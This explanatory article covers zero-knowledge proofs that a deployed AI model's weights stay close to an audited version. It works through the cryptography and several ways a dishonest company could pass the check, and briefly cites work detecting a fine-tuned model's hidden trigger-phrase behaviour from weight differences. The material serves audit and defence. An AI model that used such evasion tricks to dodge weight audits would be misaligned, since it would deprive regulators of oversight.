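# Zero-knowledge proofs that two hidden vectors are close, and their use in verifying claims about AI systems

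## What does it mean to prove that two hidden vectors are close?

A zero-knowledge proof of closeness is a cryptographic method for showing that two secret lists of numbers differ by no more than a stated amount, without revealing either list. When the method is applied to AI, each list holds a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Suppose a regulator has tested one set of weights, and the company that owns them later fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on new data) and deploys the result. The company wants to show the regulator that the deployed weights differ little from the tested ones, without handing over either set.

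The regulator has some reason to ask. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that people who reach a model only through an online interface cannot check which version answers them. It may be cheaper to run than the one they paid for. The European Union's AI Act pushes towards outside audits, while companies want to keep their models secret, and Balan and her co-authors see cryptographic proofs as a way to meet both needs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations quite often claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another.

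In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) want to use closeness proofs to tie a deployed model to a tested one. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A participant can prove that its hidden update is small enough not to swamp the others, and *Armadillo* (2025) builds such proofs into the step that adds up the updates. Hardware does not always reproduce a training run exactly, so an auditor who repeats a run to check it could use a distance bound to set how far the two sets of final weights may differ.

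### Distance between two models

Two models of the same architecture have weight arrays of the same shapes in the same places. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on storing models compactly, describes the obvious way to line up their weights, which is to take the arrays in their stored order and write each one out row by row. This turns each model into a single long list, or vector, in which every weight has a fixed position.

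If a model had four weights instead of billions, the tested model might be (0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.30) and the deployed one (0.52, −0.21, 0.08, 0.34). The differences are 0.02, −0.01, −0.02 and 0.04. Their squares are 0.0004, 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0016, which add up to 0.0025, and the square root of that is 0.05. This is the L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to more dimensions. When the weights form a matrix, the same number is usually called the Frobenius norm of the difference. If the regulator allows a distance of up to 0.06, written ε (epsilon), the company's claim is true.

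One can also set a separate bound for each matrix, as Shang et al. do. Bounds of ε₁, ε₂, … on the separate matrices imply a bound of √(ε₁² + ε₂² + …) on the whole model. Their test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, set a bound of 3.0 on each of 24 matrices, which allows a joint distance of up to 14.7 (own calculation). The separate bounds are stricter than this joint bound alone, because they stop the fine-tuner from concentrating all the permitted change in one matrix.

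Closeness in this sense separates related models from unrelated ones. *ZipLLM* compares the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with three fine-tuned variants, position by position, and finds only minor changes. Mistral models, which had a different origin, differ far more from the same Llama model.

### Hashes and disclosed differences

Engineers usually check that two files match by comparing hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Identical files give identical strings, and changing a single digit gives a string with no visible relation to the old one. This suits hashes to detecting tampering, but they can't measure distance. Any fine-tuning changes the hash, so the regulator would get the answer "not equal" for the four-weight example above, just as if the company had swapped in a completely different model.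 Shang and his co-authors point out that a hash check cannot distinguish an arbitrary rewrite from an update made with LoRA, a popular method that confines fine-tuning to changes of a simple algebraic form (low rank).

Alternatively, the company could send the difference between the two vectors and let the regulator compute its length. But the deployed weights are the tested weights plus the difference, so anyone who has the difference and one model can compute the other. If the starting point was a public model, sending the difference reveals the fine-tuned one to the regulator.

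Recent work shows how much a reader can then learn about the training. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used only the original and fine-tuned weights to pick substitute training texts from a public collection. On a news classification task, a model trained on these texts reached 80% accuracy, against 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the expert benchmark. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of data in a fine-tuning set. Its average error per category was 0.046 for the language model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal proportions. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes, including a topic it brings up only after a secret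 trigger phrase. The add-on scored 4.76 out of 5 on unseen cases, while asking the model twenty questions without the trigger scored 1.38. However, the add-on does not carry over to other kinds of task.

All three methods need a full model as well as the difference. In the regulator's case, where both models are secret, there is weaker evidence that the difference leaks information. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can recover the subject area of the training data from statistics of the weight change, but less well than from the model's outputs or internal activations. A company would still be unwise to assume that revealing the difference is harmless.

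The full difference is also large. Shang and his co-authors put it at 216 MB for GPT-2, which looks too low. That figure matches the size of the 24 feed-forward matrices alone at four bytes per weight, and all 124 million weights would take about 496 MB (own calculation).

### Commitments and the formal claim

The company can instead hand over a commitment to each model, which is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The company computes Com(W; r) from the weights W and a random number r, publishes the result, and keeps W and r secret. The commitment is *binding* if nobody can later open it to different data, and *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the data inside.

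The commitment includes a random number to keep the weights hidden. Without it, the same weights would always give the same commitment. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that a row of weights can take only a limited range of values after rounding, so an auditor who suspects a particular row could compute its commitment and see whether it matches. Their scheme adds a fresh random term to each row's commitment, which makes the commitment uniformly distributed whatever the row contains.

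We write W₀ for the tested weights (the base model) and W* for the deployed weights (the updated model).

- Public inputs: the commitments C₀ and C*, and the bound ε.
- Secrets: the vectors W₀ and W*, and the random numbers r₀ and r*.
- Claim: C₀ = Com(W₀; r₀), C* = Com(W*; r*), and ‖W* − W₀‖₂ ≤ ε.

The prover makes the claim and holds the secrets, and the verifier checks the claim. Shang and his co-authors give the same relation for a general class of permitted changes, but they list only the two weight vectors as secrets, even though their equations also use r₀ and r*. This omission matters in their setting, where a trusted provider commits to the base model and a different, untrusted party fine-tunes it. The fine-tuner needs r₀ from the provider as well as the weights.

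The proof has to establish that the prover knows vectors and random numbers that satisfy the three conditions, which cryptographers call a proof of knowledge. Proving only that such values exist would be useless to the regulator. With a perfectly hiding commitment, every vector is a possible opening of C* for some value of r*, even if no computer could find that value, so suitable vectors exist for any two commitments. Because the commitments are also binding, a prover who knows one opening cannot find a second, so the vectors used in the proof must be the ones the prover committed to.

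The verifier should choose ε, and Shang and his co-authors assign that choice to the regulator or whoever else sets the policy. The actual distance stays secret. In the example, the regulator would learn that it is at most 0.06, but not that it is 0.05. A company that kept proving tighter bounds would gradually reveal the distance.

### What the proof has to guarantee

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To show formally that it reveals nothing else, one must give a procedure, called the simulator, that uses only the public inputs and still produces a record of the conversation that nobody can tell from a real one. If someone without the weights could have written the record, it holds no information about the weights.

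The proof must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds, and sound, meaning that a prover with a false claim fails. Soundness is probabilistic because the verifier asks random questions, and a cheating prover might happen to get one it can answer. The chance of this is called the soundness error. Thaler (2023), in the standard textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, explains that repetition shrinks it. If a false claim passes one round with probability 1/3 and the prover must pass every round, 81 rounds bring the chance below 2⁻¹²⁸ (own calculation). Modern protocols mostly reach such a low error without repetition, by drawing their questions from a very large set.

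Most practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power, because someone who could break the underlying cryptography could also forge a proof. Such a system is strictly called an *argument*, though Balan and her co-authors use "zero-knowledge proof" for both. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang and colleagues bound the total chance of a lucky question over a whole audit below 2⁻²⁰⁹. Their overall security level is about 127 bits, roughly a chance of 2⁻¹²⁷, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that someone breaks the commitment or its openings, which is assumed to be hard.

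Lastly, a regulator will want the proof to be succinct, meaning much shorter than the data it concerns and much faster to check. Producing the proof takes more computation than checking it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write that these proofs suit machine learning because checking them takes little computation and the verifier never needs the secrets. Liang and colleagues prove how well a hidden model scores on an auditor's texts, rather than a distance. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, they report a 17 MiB proof that takes 0.43 seconds to check. The weights themselves would fill about 2.6 GB at two bytes each (own calculation). The reported timings add up separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, so they indicate only the scale.

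Succinctness and zero-knowledge are separate properties, but Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often label proofs "ZK" when they are only succinct. Such a proof may leak information about the weights, so a company that wants to keep its weights secret should check that any proof system it buys is also zero-knowledge.

### Weights as whole numbers

Most proof systems compute in a finite field rather than with decimals. A finite field here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. For example, Mysten Labs' blog post *Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* notes that 9 and −1 are the same modulo 5. The field in *zkLLMPoT* has about 2²⁵⁵ elements.

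Fixed-point encoding turns the weights into field elements. Both parties agree on a public scale s. The prover multiplies each weight by s, rounds down to a whole number, and represents a negative number −a by p − a. With s = 100 and p = 10,007, the tested model above becomes (50, 9987, 10, 30) and the deployed one (52, 9986, 8, 34). Subtracting gives 2, 10006, 10005 and 4. The middle two stand for −1 and −2, and their squares modulo p are 1 and 4. The sum of squares is 25, which is below the scaled limit of (100 × 0.06)² = 36.

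Subtraction, squaring and addition work in the field as they do with ordinary integers, but the comparison with 36 does not, because the field's elements have no meaningful order (10,006 is also −1). The comparison needs a separate tool, the range proof, and a guarantee that the sum never reaches p, since it could then wrap around to a small number.

Rounding also introduces error, because the proof concerns the encoded weights and not the originals. At scale s, each difference can be off by almost 1/s, so the distance between two vectors of n weights can be off by almost √n/s. For 1.3 billion weights, that is up to 0.55 at a scale of 2¹⁶ and about 0.002 at a scale of 2²⁴ (own calculation). Whether an error of 0.55 is tolerable depends on the bound ε, so the regulator ought to set the scale and ε together.

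### Proofs without a conversation

If the verifier has to ask random questions, it has to be present, and each new verifier needs a new conversation. With the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover instead computes each question by hashing the messages it has produced so far. A good hash function is unpredictable enough that the prover cannot steer the question towards one it can answer, and anyone can recompute the hashes afterwards. The company could then publish a single file for every regulator to check.

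Two precautions follow, and Thaler discusses both. The hash must cover the prover's messages and the statement being proved, which for a distance claim means C₀, C* and ε. If it leaves out the statement, a cheating prover can produce the answers first and then look for a statement that fits them. Several deployed proof systems had this flaw.

The other precaution is to make the soundness error smaller than a live conversation would require. In a live conversation, the verifier sees each failed attempt, and each attempt takes time. At one attempt per second, a cheating prover would need more than 30 years to make 2³⁰ attempts, and with a soundness error of 2⁻⁶⁰ its chance of success would still be only about 2⁻³⁰. With Fiat-Shamir, the prover can try in private as fast as it can compute hashes. For a distance claim, it only has to pick a new r*, which changes C* and therefore all the questions.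 Making about 2⁶⁰ attempts is affordable. Thaler cites a cost of $45,000 for nearly 2⁶⁴ hash evaluations in 2020. The usual recommendation for proofs of this kind is therefore 100 to 128 bits of security.

Repeating a weak protocol does not make it secure here either. In the 81-round example, a prover cheating in a live exchange has to get lucky 81 times in a row. Under Fiat-Shamir, the same prover can retry each round until it succeeds before moving on to the next. This takes about three tries per round, or 243 in all (own calculation).

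## How can a proof establish an exact distance bound?

An exact proof follows the same arithmetic as the four-weight example. The company encodes both sets of weights as integers and commits to them, and the verifier subtracts one commitment from the other. The company then proves that it summed the squared differences correctly and that the sum is at most ε². Standard tools exist for each step. Most of the difficulty comes from the finite field, where a very long vector can appear to have length zero.

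### Encoding BF16 weights

Large models usually store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Every BF16 number is a multiple of the smallest positive one, 2⁻¹³³, and the largest is just under 2¹²⁸, so encoding the full range exactly as integers takes about 261 bits per weight, plus a sign (own calculation). A single weight encoded this way could overflow the field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements that Liang and colleagues use, and the sum of 7 billion squared differences could reach about 2⁵⁵⁷.

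Trained weights occupy only a small part of that range, so fixed-point encoding with a step of 2⁻ˢ is enough in practice. For n weights, the rounding error in the distance is at most √n × 2⁻ˢ. With 7 billion weights, this bound is about 1.3 at s = 16 and 0.005 at s = 24 (own calculation). Rounding to the nearest step has the same worst case as rounding down, because errors of half a step in each vector can add up to a whole step.

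The worst case arises only if nearly all the weights are tiny. BF16 numbers have eight significant bits, so any weight of size 2⁷⁻ˢ or more is already a whole multiple of 2⁻ˢ, and rounding doesn't change it. At s = 24 that covers every weight above about 0.000008, and at s = 16 every weight above about 0.002 (own calculation). A company could avoid the error altogether by deploying the rounded weights. Liang and colleagues prove their statements about an integer copy of the model, so they don't have to encode floating-point arithmetic. A regulator who relies on such a proof should ask whether the company runs the integer copy or the original model.

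### Subtracting one commitment from the other

*Armadillo* uses Pedersen vector commitments, which live in a group: a set of elements that anyone can multiply, but in which nobody is supposed to be able to recover an exponent from the result. The public parameters are one group element Gᵢ for each position in the vector, and an extra element H. The commitment to a vector v with random number r is

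C = G₁^v₁ · G₂^v₂ · … · Gₙ^vₙ · H^r.

Dividing C* by C₀ subtracts the exponents. The quotient is a commitment to Δ = W* − W₀ with random number r* − r₀, and in the four-weight example its exponents are 2, −1, −2 and 4. The verifier can do the division without the company's help. The division only makes sense if both commitments use the same group elements, the same step and the same order of weights.

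A proof that the quotient is short does not show that the prover knows either model. Someone who knows neither could multiply C₀ by a commitment to a small vector, publish the result as C*, and truthfully prove that the quotient is short. The formal claim requires the prover to know the weights, so the prover must also show that it can open C*. *Armadillo* takes a related precaution for protocols that multiply several published commitments together. It first raises each commitment to its own random power, which stops a prover from shifting content between them while keeping the product the same.

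### Inner-product arguments

The sum of squared differences is the inner product of Δ with itself, where the inner product ⟨a, b⟩ of two vectors is what you get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. An inner-product argument proves that two committed vectors a and b have the inner product c. *Armadillo* takes its version from a proof system called Bulletproofs, which halves the vectors in every round. The prover splits a and b into left and right halves and commits to the cross terms ⟨a_L, b_R⟩ and ⟨a_R, b_L⟩. The verifier replies with a random number x, and the protocol continues with two vectors of half the length:

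a′ = x·a_L + x⁻¹·a_R  and  b′ = x⁻¹·b_L + x·b_R.

Multiplying these out gives ⟨a′, b′⟩ = ⟨a, b⟩ + x²⟨a_L, b_R⟩ + x⁻²⟨a_R, b_L⟩. The prover fixed the cross terms before it saw x, so a false claim about the long vectors almost always becomes a false claim about the short ones. After 33 rounds, a vector of 7 billion entries is reduced to a single number.

To use this argument for a secret distance, the prover must also show that a and b are the same vector, since the argument keeps them on separate lists of group elements. The prover must also hide the shrunken vectors, because a plain inner-product argument is not zero-knowledge. In *Armadillo*, the prover commits to two random masks, d_a and d_b, receives a random number χ, and runs the argument on Δ + χd_a and Δ + χd_b. Their inner product is ⟨Δ, Δ⟩ + χt₁ + χ²t₂. The prover has committed to t₁ and t₂ in advance, so the verifier can check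 the remaining term, ⟨Δ, Δ⟩, without seeing Δ.

The proof's length grows only with the logarithm of n, but the verifier has to combine all n group elements to follow the folding. For a 7-billion-weight model, the regulator would get a very short proof that takes a long time to check.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, leaves the verifier far less work. It numbers the positions of the vector in binary, so four entries have the positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. Seven billion entries need 33 binary digits, since 2³² is about 4.3 billion. The company therefore pads the vector with zeros to a length of 2³³. Exactly one polynomial Δ̃(x₁, …, x₃₃) has degree at most one in each variable and takes the vector's values at these positions. The protocol depends on the verifier also being able to ask for the polynomial's value at points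 that are not positions in the vector.

Suppose the prover claims that the squares of Δ̃ over all 2³³ positions add up to S. The prover and verifier then carry out the following exchange, which *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, describes for any low-degree polynomial.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up Δ̃² over all settings of the other 32, and sends the result. This is a quadratic polynomial p₁(X), which takes three numbers to write down. The verifier checks that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = S and replies with a random field element r₁.
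2. In round k, the prover fixes the first k − 1 variables at r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, leaves the next one open and sums over the rest. The verifier checks that pₖ(0) + pₖ(1) = pₖ₋₁(rₖ₋₁) and replies with rₖ.
3. After round 33, the verifier checks that p₃₃(r₃₃) is the square of Δ̃(r₁, …, r₃₃).

The four-weight example takes two rounds (own calculation). The differences are 2, −1, −2 and 4, and S is 25. The prover first sends p₁(X) = 41X² − 26X + 5, and the verifier checks that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = 5 + 20 = 25. The verifier then picks r₁ = 3 and computes p₁(3) = 296. The prover sends p₂(X) = 576X² − 480X + 100, and the verifier checks that p₂(0) + p₂(1) = 100 + 196 = 296. The verifier picks r₂ = 2 and computes p₂(2) = 1,444, which must equal the square of Δ̃(3, 2). Since Δ̃(3, 2) = 38 and 38² = 1,444, the claim passes.

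The verifier needs a polynomial commitment to check the 38. This lets the prover commit to a polynomial and later reveal its value at one point, with a short proof that the value is right. The company commits to the polynomials of both models and opens both at (3, 2), which gives 330 for the tested weights and 368 for the deployed ones, a difference of 38. The verifier subtracts the opened values rather than the commitments, so the method also works with commitments that cannot be subtracted, such as those built from hashes. Liang and colleagues compute the weight commitments once per model and reuse them in every audit, so a company that uses their scheme could base a distance proof and a proof of test scores on the same commitment.

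A prover with a false S has to send a false p₁, since the true one would fail the first check. Two different quadratic polynomials agree in at most two points, so unless r₁ is one of them, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. Over 33 rounds, its chance of escaping detection is at most 66/p, or about 2⁻²⁴⁹ in a field of p ≈ 2²⁵⁵ elements (own calculation). Bitan and colleagues note that the chance in any single round is also tiny, at most 2/p here. The retry attack on the 81-round protocol relied on weak individual rounds, so it would help a cheating prover very little here.

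The messages leak information. In the example, p₁(0) = 5 reveals the squared length of the first half of the difference. The blog post *DekartProof* describes the usual remedy. The prover commits to a random polynomial g and runs the protocol on the original polynomial plus α·g, for a random α that the verifier chooses. It is enough for g to be a sum of random one-variable polynomials, which has only about a hundred coefficients for 33 variables (own calculation). The prover also puts a random value in a spare position of the committed vector and excludes it from the sum, so that opening the commitment at a random point reveals nothing about the weights.

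Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, divides the prover's work into committing to data and proving that the committed data is well formed, and argues that sumcheck keeps both small. In a distance proof, the prover has to commit only to the weights, not to the 7 billion squares. Shang and colleagues reject general-purpose proofs because the work they require grows in proportion to the number of weights, and they test the length with random projections instead. But a prover has to read every weight to commit to it, so some work proportional to the number of weights is unavoidable, and the important question is how much the proof adds per weight.

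Bitan and colleagues have also adapted sumcheck to approximate arithmetic, so that the prover and verifier could compute with floating-point numbers without encoding them as integers. This takes a lot of extra precision. For the inner product of two vectors with 2³⁰ entries, the verifier has an even chance of catching a false claim only if the claim's error is at least 2¹¹¹ times the tolerance in its checks. Lowering the soundness error to 2⁻³⁰ raises that factor to 2²²⁷. Nobody has shown how to combine the method with a polynomial commitment that tolerates small errors, so it cannot yet handle hidden weights.

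### Turning the sum into a bound

If the prover announced S, the verifier would learn the exact distance, so the prover can instead commit to S and prove that ε² − S is not negative, with ε² in the same scaled units as S. In the example, ε² − S = 36 − 25 = 11.

One way is a range proof based on binary digits. The prover commits to the binary digits of the difference, 11, which are 001011. The prover then proves that each digit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, so it is 0 or 1, and that the digits, weighted by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the difference. If the regulator had set the bound at 0.04, the difference would be 16 − 25 = −9. Modulo 10,007 this is 9,998, which does not fit into six binary digits, so the proof would fail.

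*Armadillo* uses a theorem that Lagrange proved in 1770: every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares. If the squared distance is 25 and the bound is 36, the gap is 11, which equals 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². The prover appends 3, 1, 1 and 0 to the difference vector and proves that the longer vector has a squared length of exactly 36. Since squares are never negative, the original vector's squared length is at most 36. This method adds four entries to the vector and replaces the inequality with an equation whose right-hand side is public. Finding the four squares is quick even for very large numbers.

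Gao, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Succinct Range Proof for Polynomial-based Vector Commitment* why most range proofs nevertheless use digits. The earliest proofs with four squares were slow because they needed groups with very large elements. Nobody knows how many elements those groups have, so exponents behave like true integers. In the faster groups that cryptographers prefer today, exponents are numbers modulo a known prime, so a sum of squares can wrap around.

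### Wraparound

If two hidden vectors differ by (10, 1), their squared distance is 100 + 1 = 101, which is 0 modulo the prime 101. A proof that only checks this sum in the field of integers modulo 101 would accept the vectors as identical.

A larger prime alone does not solve the problem. Every element of a prime field is a sum of two squares, so a cheating prover can commit to a completely different model and then choose two entries of the difference to make the sum of squares equal whatever value it needs. Those two entries will usually be very large. But they could sit where they don't affect the model's answers, such as among the weights for a word fragment that never occurs in practice, or in the padding, which has about 1.6 billion positions for a 7-billion-weight model (own calculation).

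If all the entries are small, it is easy to choose a large enough prime. Two 16-bit integers differ by less than 2¹⁶, so each squared difference is below 2³². For a trillion entries, or about 2⁴⁰, the squared differences add up to less than about 2⁷². A 64-bit field is therefore too small for a trillion weights, but a 128-bit field is more than large enough. A company that proves a separate bound for each matrix can use a smaller field, because the sum for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix stays below 2⁵⁶. At s = 24, with weights of absolute value at most 128, the sum for a 7-billion-weight model stays below 2⁹⁷ (all own calculations).

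The sumcheck error also sets a minimum field size. In a field of 2⁷³ elements, the error would be about 2⁻⁶⁷, which is too high for a proof that uses the Fiat-Shamir transform. A system with such a small field has to draw its random questions from a larger field that extends it.

The prover still has to show that the entries are small, and *Armadillo* describes an exact and an approximate way to do it. The exact proof puts a limit B on every entry. For an entry x within the limit, B² − x² is not negative, so the prover can write it as a sum of four squares, which makes the vector five times as long. *Armadillo* uses 4(B² − x²) + 1 instead, which needs only three squares and makes the vector four times as long. This number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and a theorem of Legendre's shows that every such positive integer is a sum of three squares. For 7 billion weights, the quadratic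 proof still covers 28 billion entries, while the proof of the distance itself covers 7 billion plus four (own calculation).

The alternative is again to split each entry into digits. At 16 digits per entry, a model with 7 billion weights would have 112 billion digits (own calculation). Gao and colleagues designed their scheme for long vectors. For 16,384 entries of 64 bits each, the proof is about 0.8 kilobytes and takes 9 milliseconds to check, but 421 seconds to produce. They also describe Plonkup, which looks up each entry in a table of all permitted values. It works well when the vector is long and the table is short, as with 16-bit weights, which need a table of only 65,536 values.

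These range checks cannot replace the distance proof, because limiting each of 7 billion differences to 0.0001 would still allow a distance of 8.4 (own calculation).

The approximate proof takes less work because a loose bound on the entries is enough to rule out wraparound. *Armadillo* requires each entry to be below √(q/(2n + 8)), where q is the size of the field and n is the number of entries, so that the sum of the squares, including the four extra ones, stays below q/2. With q near 2²⁵⁵ and 7 billion weights, that limit is about 2¹¹⁰ (own calculation). Honest entries might be below 2³², so a proof that overstates their size by a factor of a trillion would still rule out wraparound.

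Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon (2022), in *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Applications*, explain how such a proof works. The verifier picks a random matrix R with entries −1, 0 and 1. The prover multiplies it by the secret vector, adds a random mask and reveals the result, which has only 128 to 256 entries. If the result is small, the secret vector must be small too. Suppose the largest entry of the secret vector is w, and hold everything in one row of R fixed except the number that multiplies w. Changing that number from 0 to 1 or −1 moves the row's result by |w|, so at most one of the three choices can leave the result's absolute value below |w|/2. No choice has a probability above one half, so with 128 rows, a vector with a large entry passes every row with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

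The final distance bound remains exact because the rough proof only has to establish that the sum of squares is below q/2. An equation that holds in the field then also holds for ordinary integers. In *Armadillo*, the rough proof adds a linear proof only slightly longer than the vector. *Armadillo*'s version of the exact per-entry check also contains a rough proof, because the check's own squares could wrap around.

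### Lattice-based proofs

Lattice-based cryptography needs proofs about length. Its basic assumption is that, given a matrix A and a vector t, it is hard to find a short vector s with As = t modulo q. If s can be any length, Gaussian elimination solves the problem easily. A proof that someone knows a lattice secret must therefore also show that the secret is short. Lyubashevsky and colleagues contrast this with older cryptography, where the secret is an exponent s with gˢ = t and a simple proof of knowledge has existed for decades.

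For a long time the available proofs were either loose or large. A common loose proof only shows that the prover knows some longer vector s̄ and a small multiplier c with As̄ = ct. That is enough for a signature, but in an encryption scheme built on it, the recipient had to guess c, and decryption was expected to take as long as an attacker had spent producing the proof. Early exact proofs used a test that a cheating prover could pass with probability up to 2/3, so they repeated it about 200 times and took up more than a megabyte. For the same standard test case, a secret of 2,048 small numbers, the proof by Lyubashevsky and colleagues takes up 14 kilobytes, compared with 33 for the best earlier method.

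Their method gets the squared length directly from a product of polynomials. The difference vector in the example becomes s(X) = 2 − X − 2X² + 4X³. The arithmetic is modulo X⁴ + 1, so X⁴ equals −1 and the inverse of X is −X³. Multiplying s(X⁻¹) by s(X) gives 25 − 16X + 16X³ (own calculation), and the constant term, 25, is the squared length. The other coefficients would reveal how the entries relate to each other, so the prover masks them with a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. The rest of the proof works as already described, using binary digits to prove the inequality and a random matrix to rule out wraparound.

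If a vector's entries are small, as fixed-point model weights are, the size of this kind of commitment does not depend on the vector's length. But the prover also sends a masked copy of the whole vector, so for billions of weights the proof would be at least as large as the model.

More recent work removes that obstacle. *RoK, Paper, SISsors*, by Klooß, Lai and colleagues, describes LaBRADOR, a system by Beullens and Seiler that folds the vector repeatedly to give a very short proof of a bound on its L2 norm. Before each fold, it splits the numbers into small digits so that the norm doesn't grow as the number of entries falls. However, the verifier has to generate the random matrix for the smallness check, which has a column for every entry. With 128 rows and 7 billion weights, that is about 900 billion random numbers (own calculation).

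Other lattice systems are quick to check but have what Klooß and colleagues call a soundness gap, meaning that the proof guarantees only a much looser bound than the one the verifier checks. With such a system, the company could pass a check for a distance of 3 with a model thousands of times farther away. The system in *RoK, Paper, SISsors* closes the gap and keeps the verifier's work small. Its proofs grow with the cube of the logarithm of the vector's length, compared with the fifth or sixth power in most of the earlier systems listed in the paper.

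It relies on a fairly new variant of the lattice assumption, and new assumptions have failed before. Klooß and colleagues report that the security proofs of two earlier schemes stopped giving any assurance when other researchers broke the assumption they relied on.

### Setup and quantum computers

The families also differ in whom the regulator has to trust during setup. Some polynomial commitments, including the widely used KZG scheme, need public parameters that someone computes from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs, so the company must not generate it alone. Gao and colleagues use KZG and note that further participants can update the parameters later, so a regulator could add its own randomness. The other systems have a transparent setup, in which anyone can recompute the parameters from public random data.

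| Approach | Setup | Checking time for n weights | Known quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen commitments with an inner-product argument | transparent | grows in proportion to n | yes |
| Sumcheck with KZG commitments | trusted | short | yes |
| Sumcheck with hash-based commitments | transparent | short, but proofs are larger | none that is efficient |
| LaBRADOR | transparent | grows in proportion to n | none that is efficient |
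| *RoK, Paper, SISsors* | transparent | short | none that is efficient |

Shor's algorithm can attack the first two approaches because it recovers exponents from group elements. A prover with a large enough quantum computer could use it to open C* to any weights and prove any distance. A quantum computer could not recover the weights from an old Pedersen commitment, because the commitment is equally consistent with every possible vector. A proof that a regulator has checked and dated before such computers exist therefore remains convincing, and the weights stay secret.

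With the lattice commitments of Lyubashevsky and colleagues, the long-term risk is to secrecy, because the weights are hidden only under the assumption that nobody can tell the commitment from random numbers. If someone refutes that assumption in twenty years, every commitment published until then could reveal information about the model behind it.

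## Can random projections replace the exact calculation?

The exact proof uses random projections only to show that the entries of the difference are too small to cause wraparound. Shang and colleagues' protocol skips the sum of squared differences and infers the distance itself from a few dozen projections. The result is approximate, so an update somewhat longer than ε can pass. The test's slack factor is how many times longer than ε an update can be and still pass with more than the permitted probability.

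Lattice cryptographers use the same idea successfully. Shang and colleagues' protocol does not provide the guarantee they state, but a different test on the same kind of projections does.

### Estimating a length from random signs

The difference vector in the four-weight example is (2, −1, −2, 4), with a squared length of 25. If a coin toss decides whether to flip the sign of each entry before the entries are added up, the total has eight equally likely outcomes, ignoring its sign: 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their squares are 1, 1, 9, 9, 25, 25, 49 and 81, which average exactly 25 (own calculation).

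The same is true of any vector Δ. If r is a vector of random signs, the projection is z = ⟨r, Δ⟩, and squaring it gives

z² = Σᵢ Δᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢrⱼΔᵢΔⱼ.

The first sum is the squared length, because every rᵢ² is 1. In the second sum, rᵢrⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so the terms average to zero.

A single projection gives a poor estimate, as the spread from 1 to 81 shows. Averaging the squares of m independent projections narrows the spread. The standard deviation of the average is at most √(2/m) times the squared length, which is 22% for 40 projections and 9% for 256 (own calculation). The percentage error in the length itself is about half that. This bound does not depend on the number of entries in Δ, so 256 projections measure a vector of 7 billion entries as accurately as one of a thousand. This is the main point of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about random projections that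 nearly preserve distances.

If a vector has many entries and no small group of them dominates, z closely follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the vector's Euclidean length. Most of the detection rates below use this approximation.

### The protocol

Shang and colleagues have published two versions of their protocol. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, give these steps for a single matrix:

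1. The prover commits to the base weights and the updated weights.
2. Both parties obtain m vectors of random signs, r₁ to rₘ, with one sign for each weight.
3. For each i, the prover computes zᵢ = ⟨rᵢ, Δ⟩, commits to it, and proves in zero knowledge that it equals ⟨rᵢ, W*⟩ − ⟨rᵢ, W₀⟩.
4. The prover adds a range proof that |zᵢ| is at most a threshold τ.

The verifier accepts if all 2m proofs are valid. The threshold is

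τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ)),

where δ is the permitted error. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which a projection exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2‖Δ‖²)). For an update no longer than ε, this puts the chance that one projection exceeds τ at δ/m or less, so all m stay within the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. An honest prover therefore rarely fails. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, the threshold is 4.40ε (own calculation).

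The parties must draw the sign vectors after the prover has published C*, either from the verifier's own randomness or by hashing the commitments. Shang and Chen list these vectors among the public parameters, which could mean that the fine-tuner knows them before it commits to the new weights. It could then choose an update of any size whose projections are all zero. For example, one of GPT-2's feed-forward matrices has about 2.4 million weights, so we would expect two or three pairs of weights to have matching signs in all 40 vectors (own calculation). Raising one weight in a pair by a million and lowering the other by a million leaves every projection at zero.

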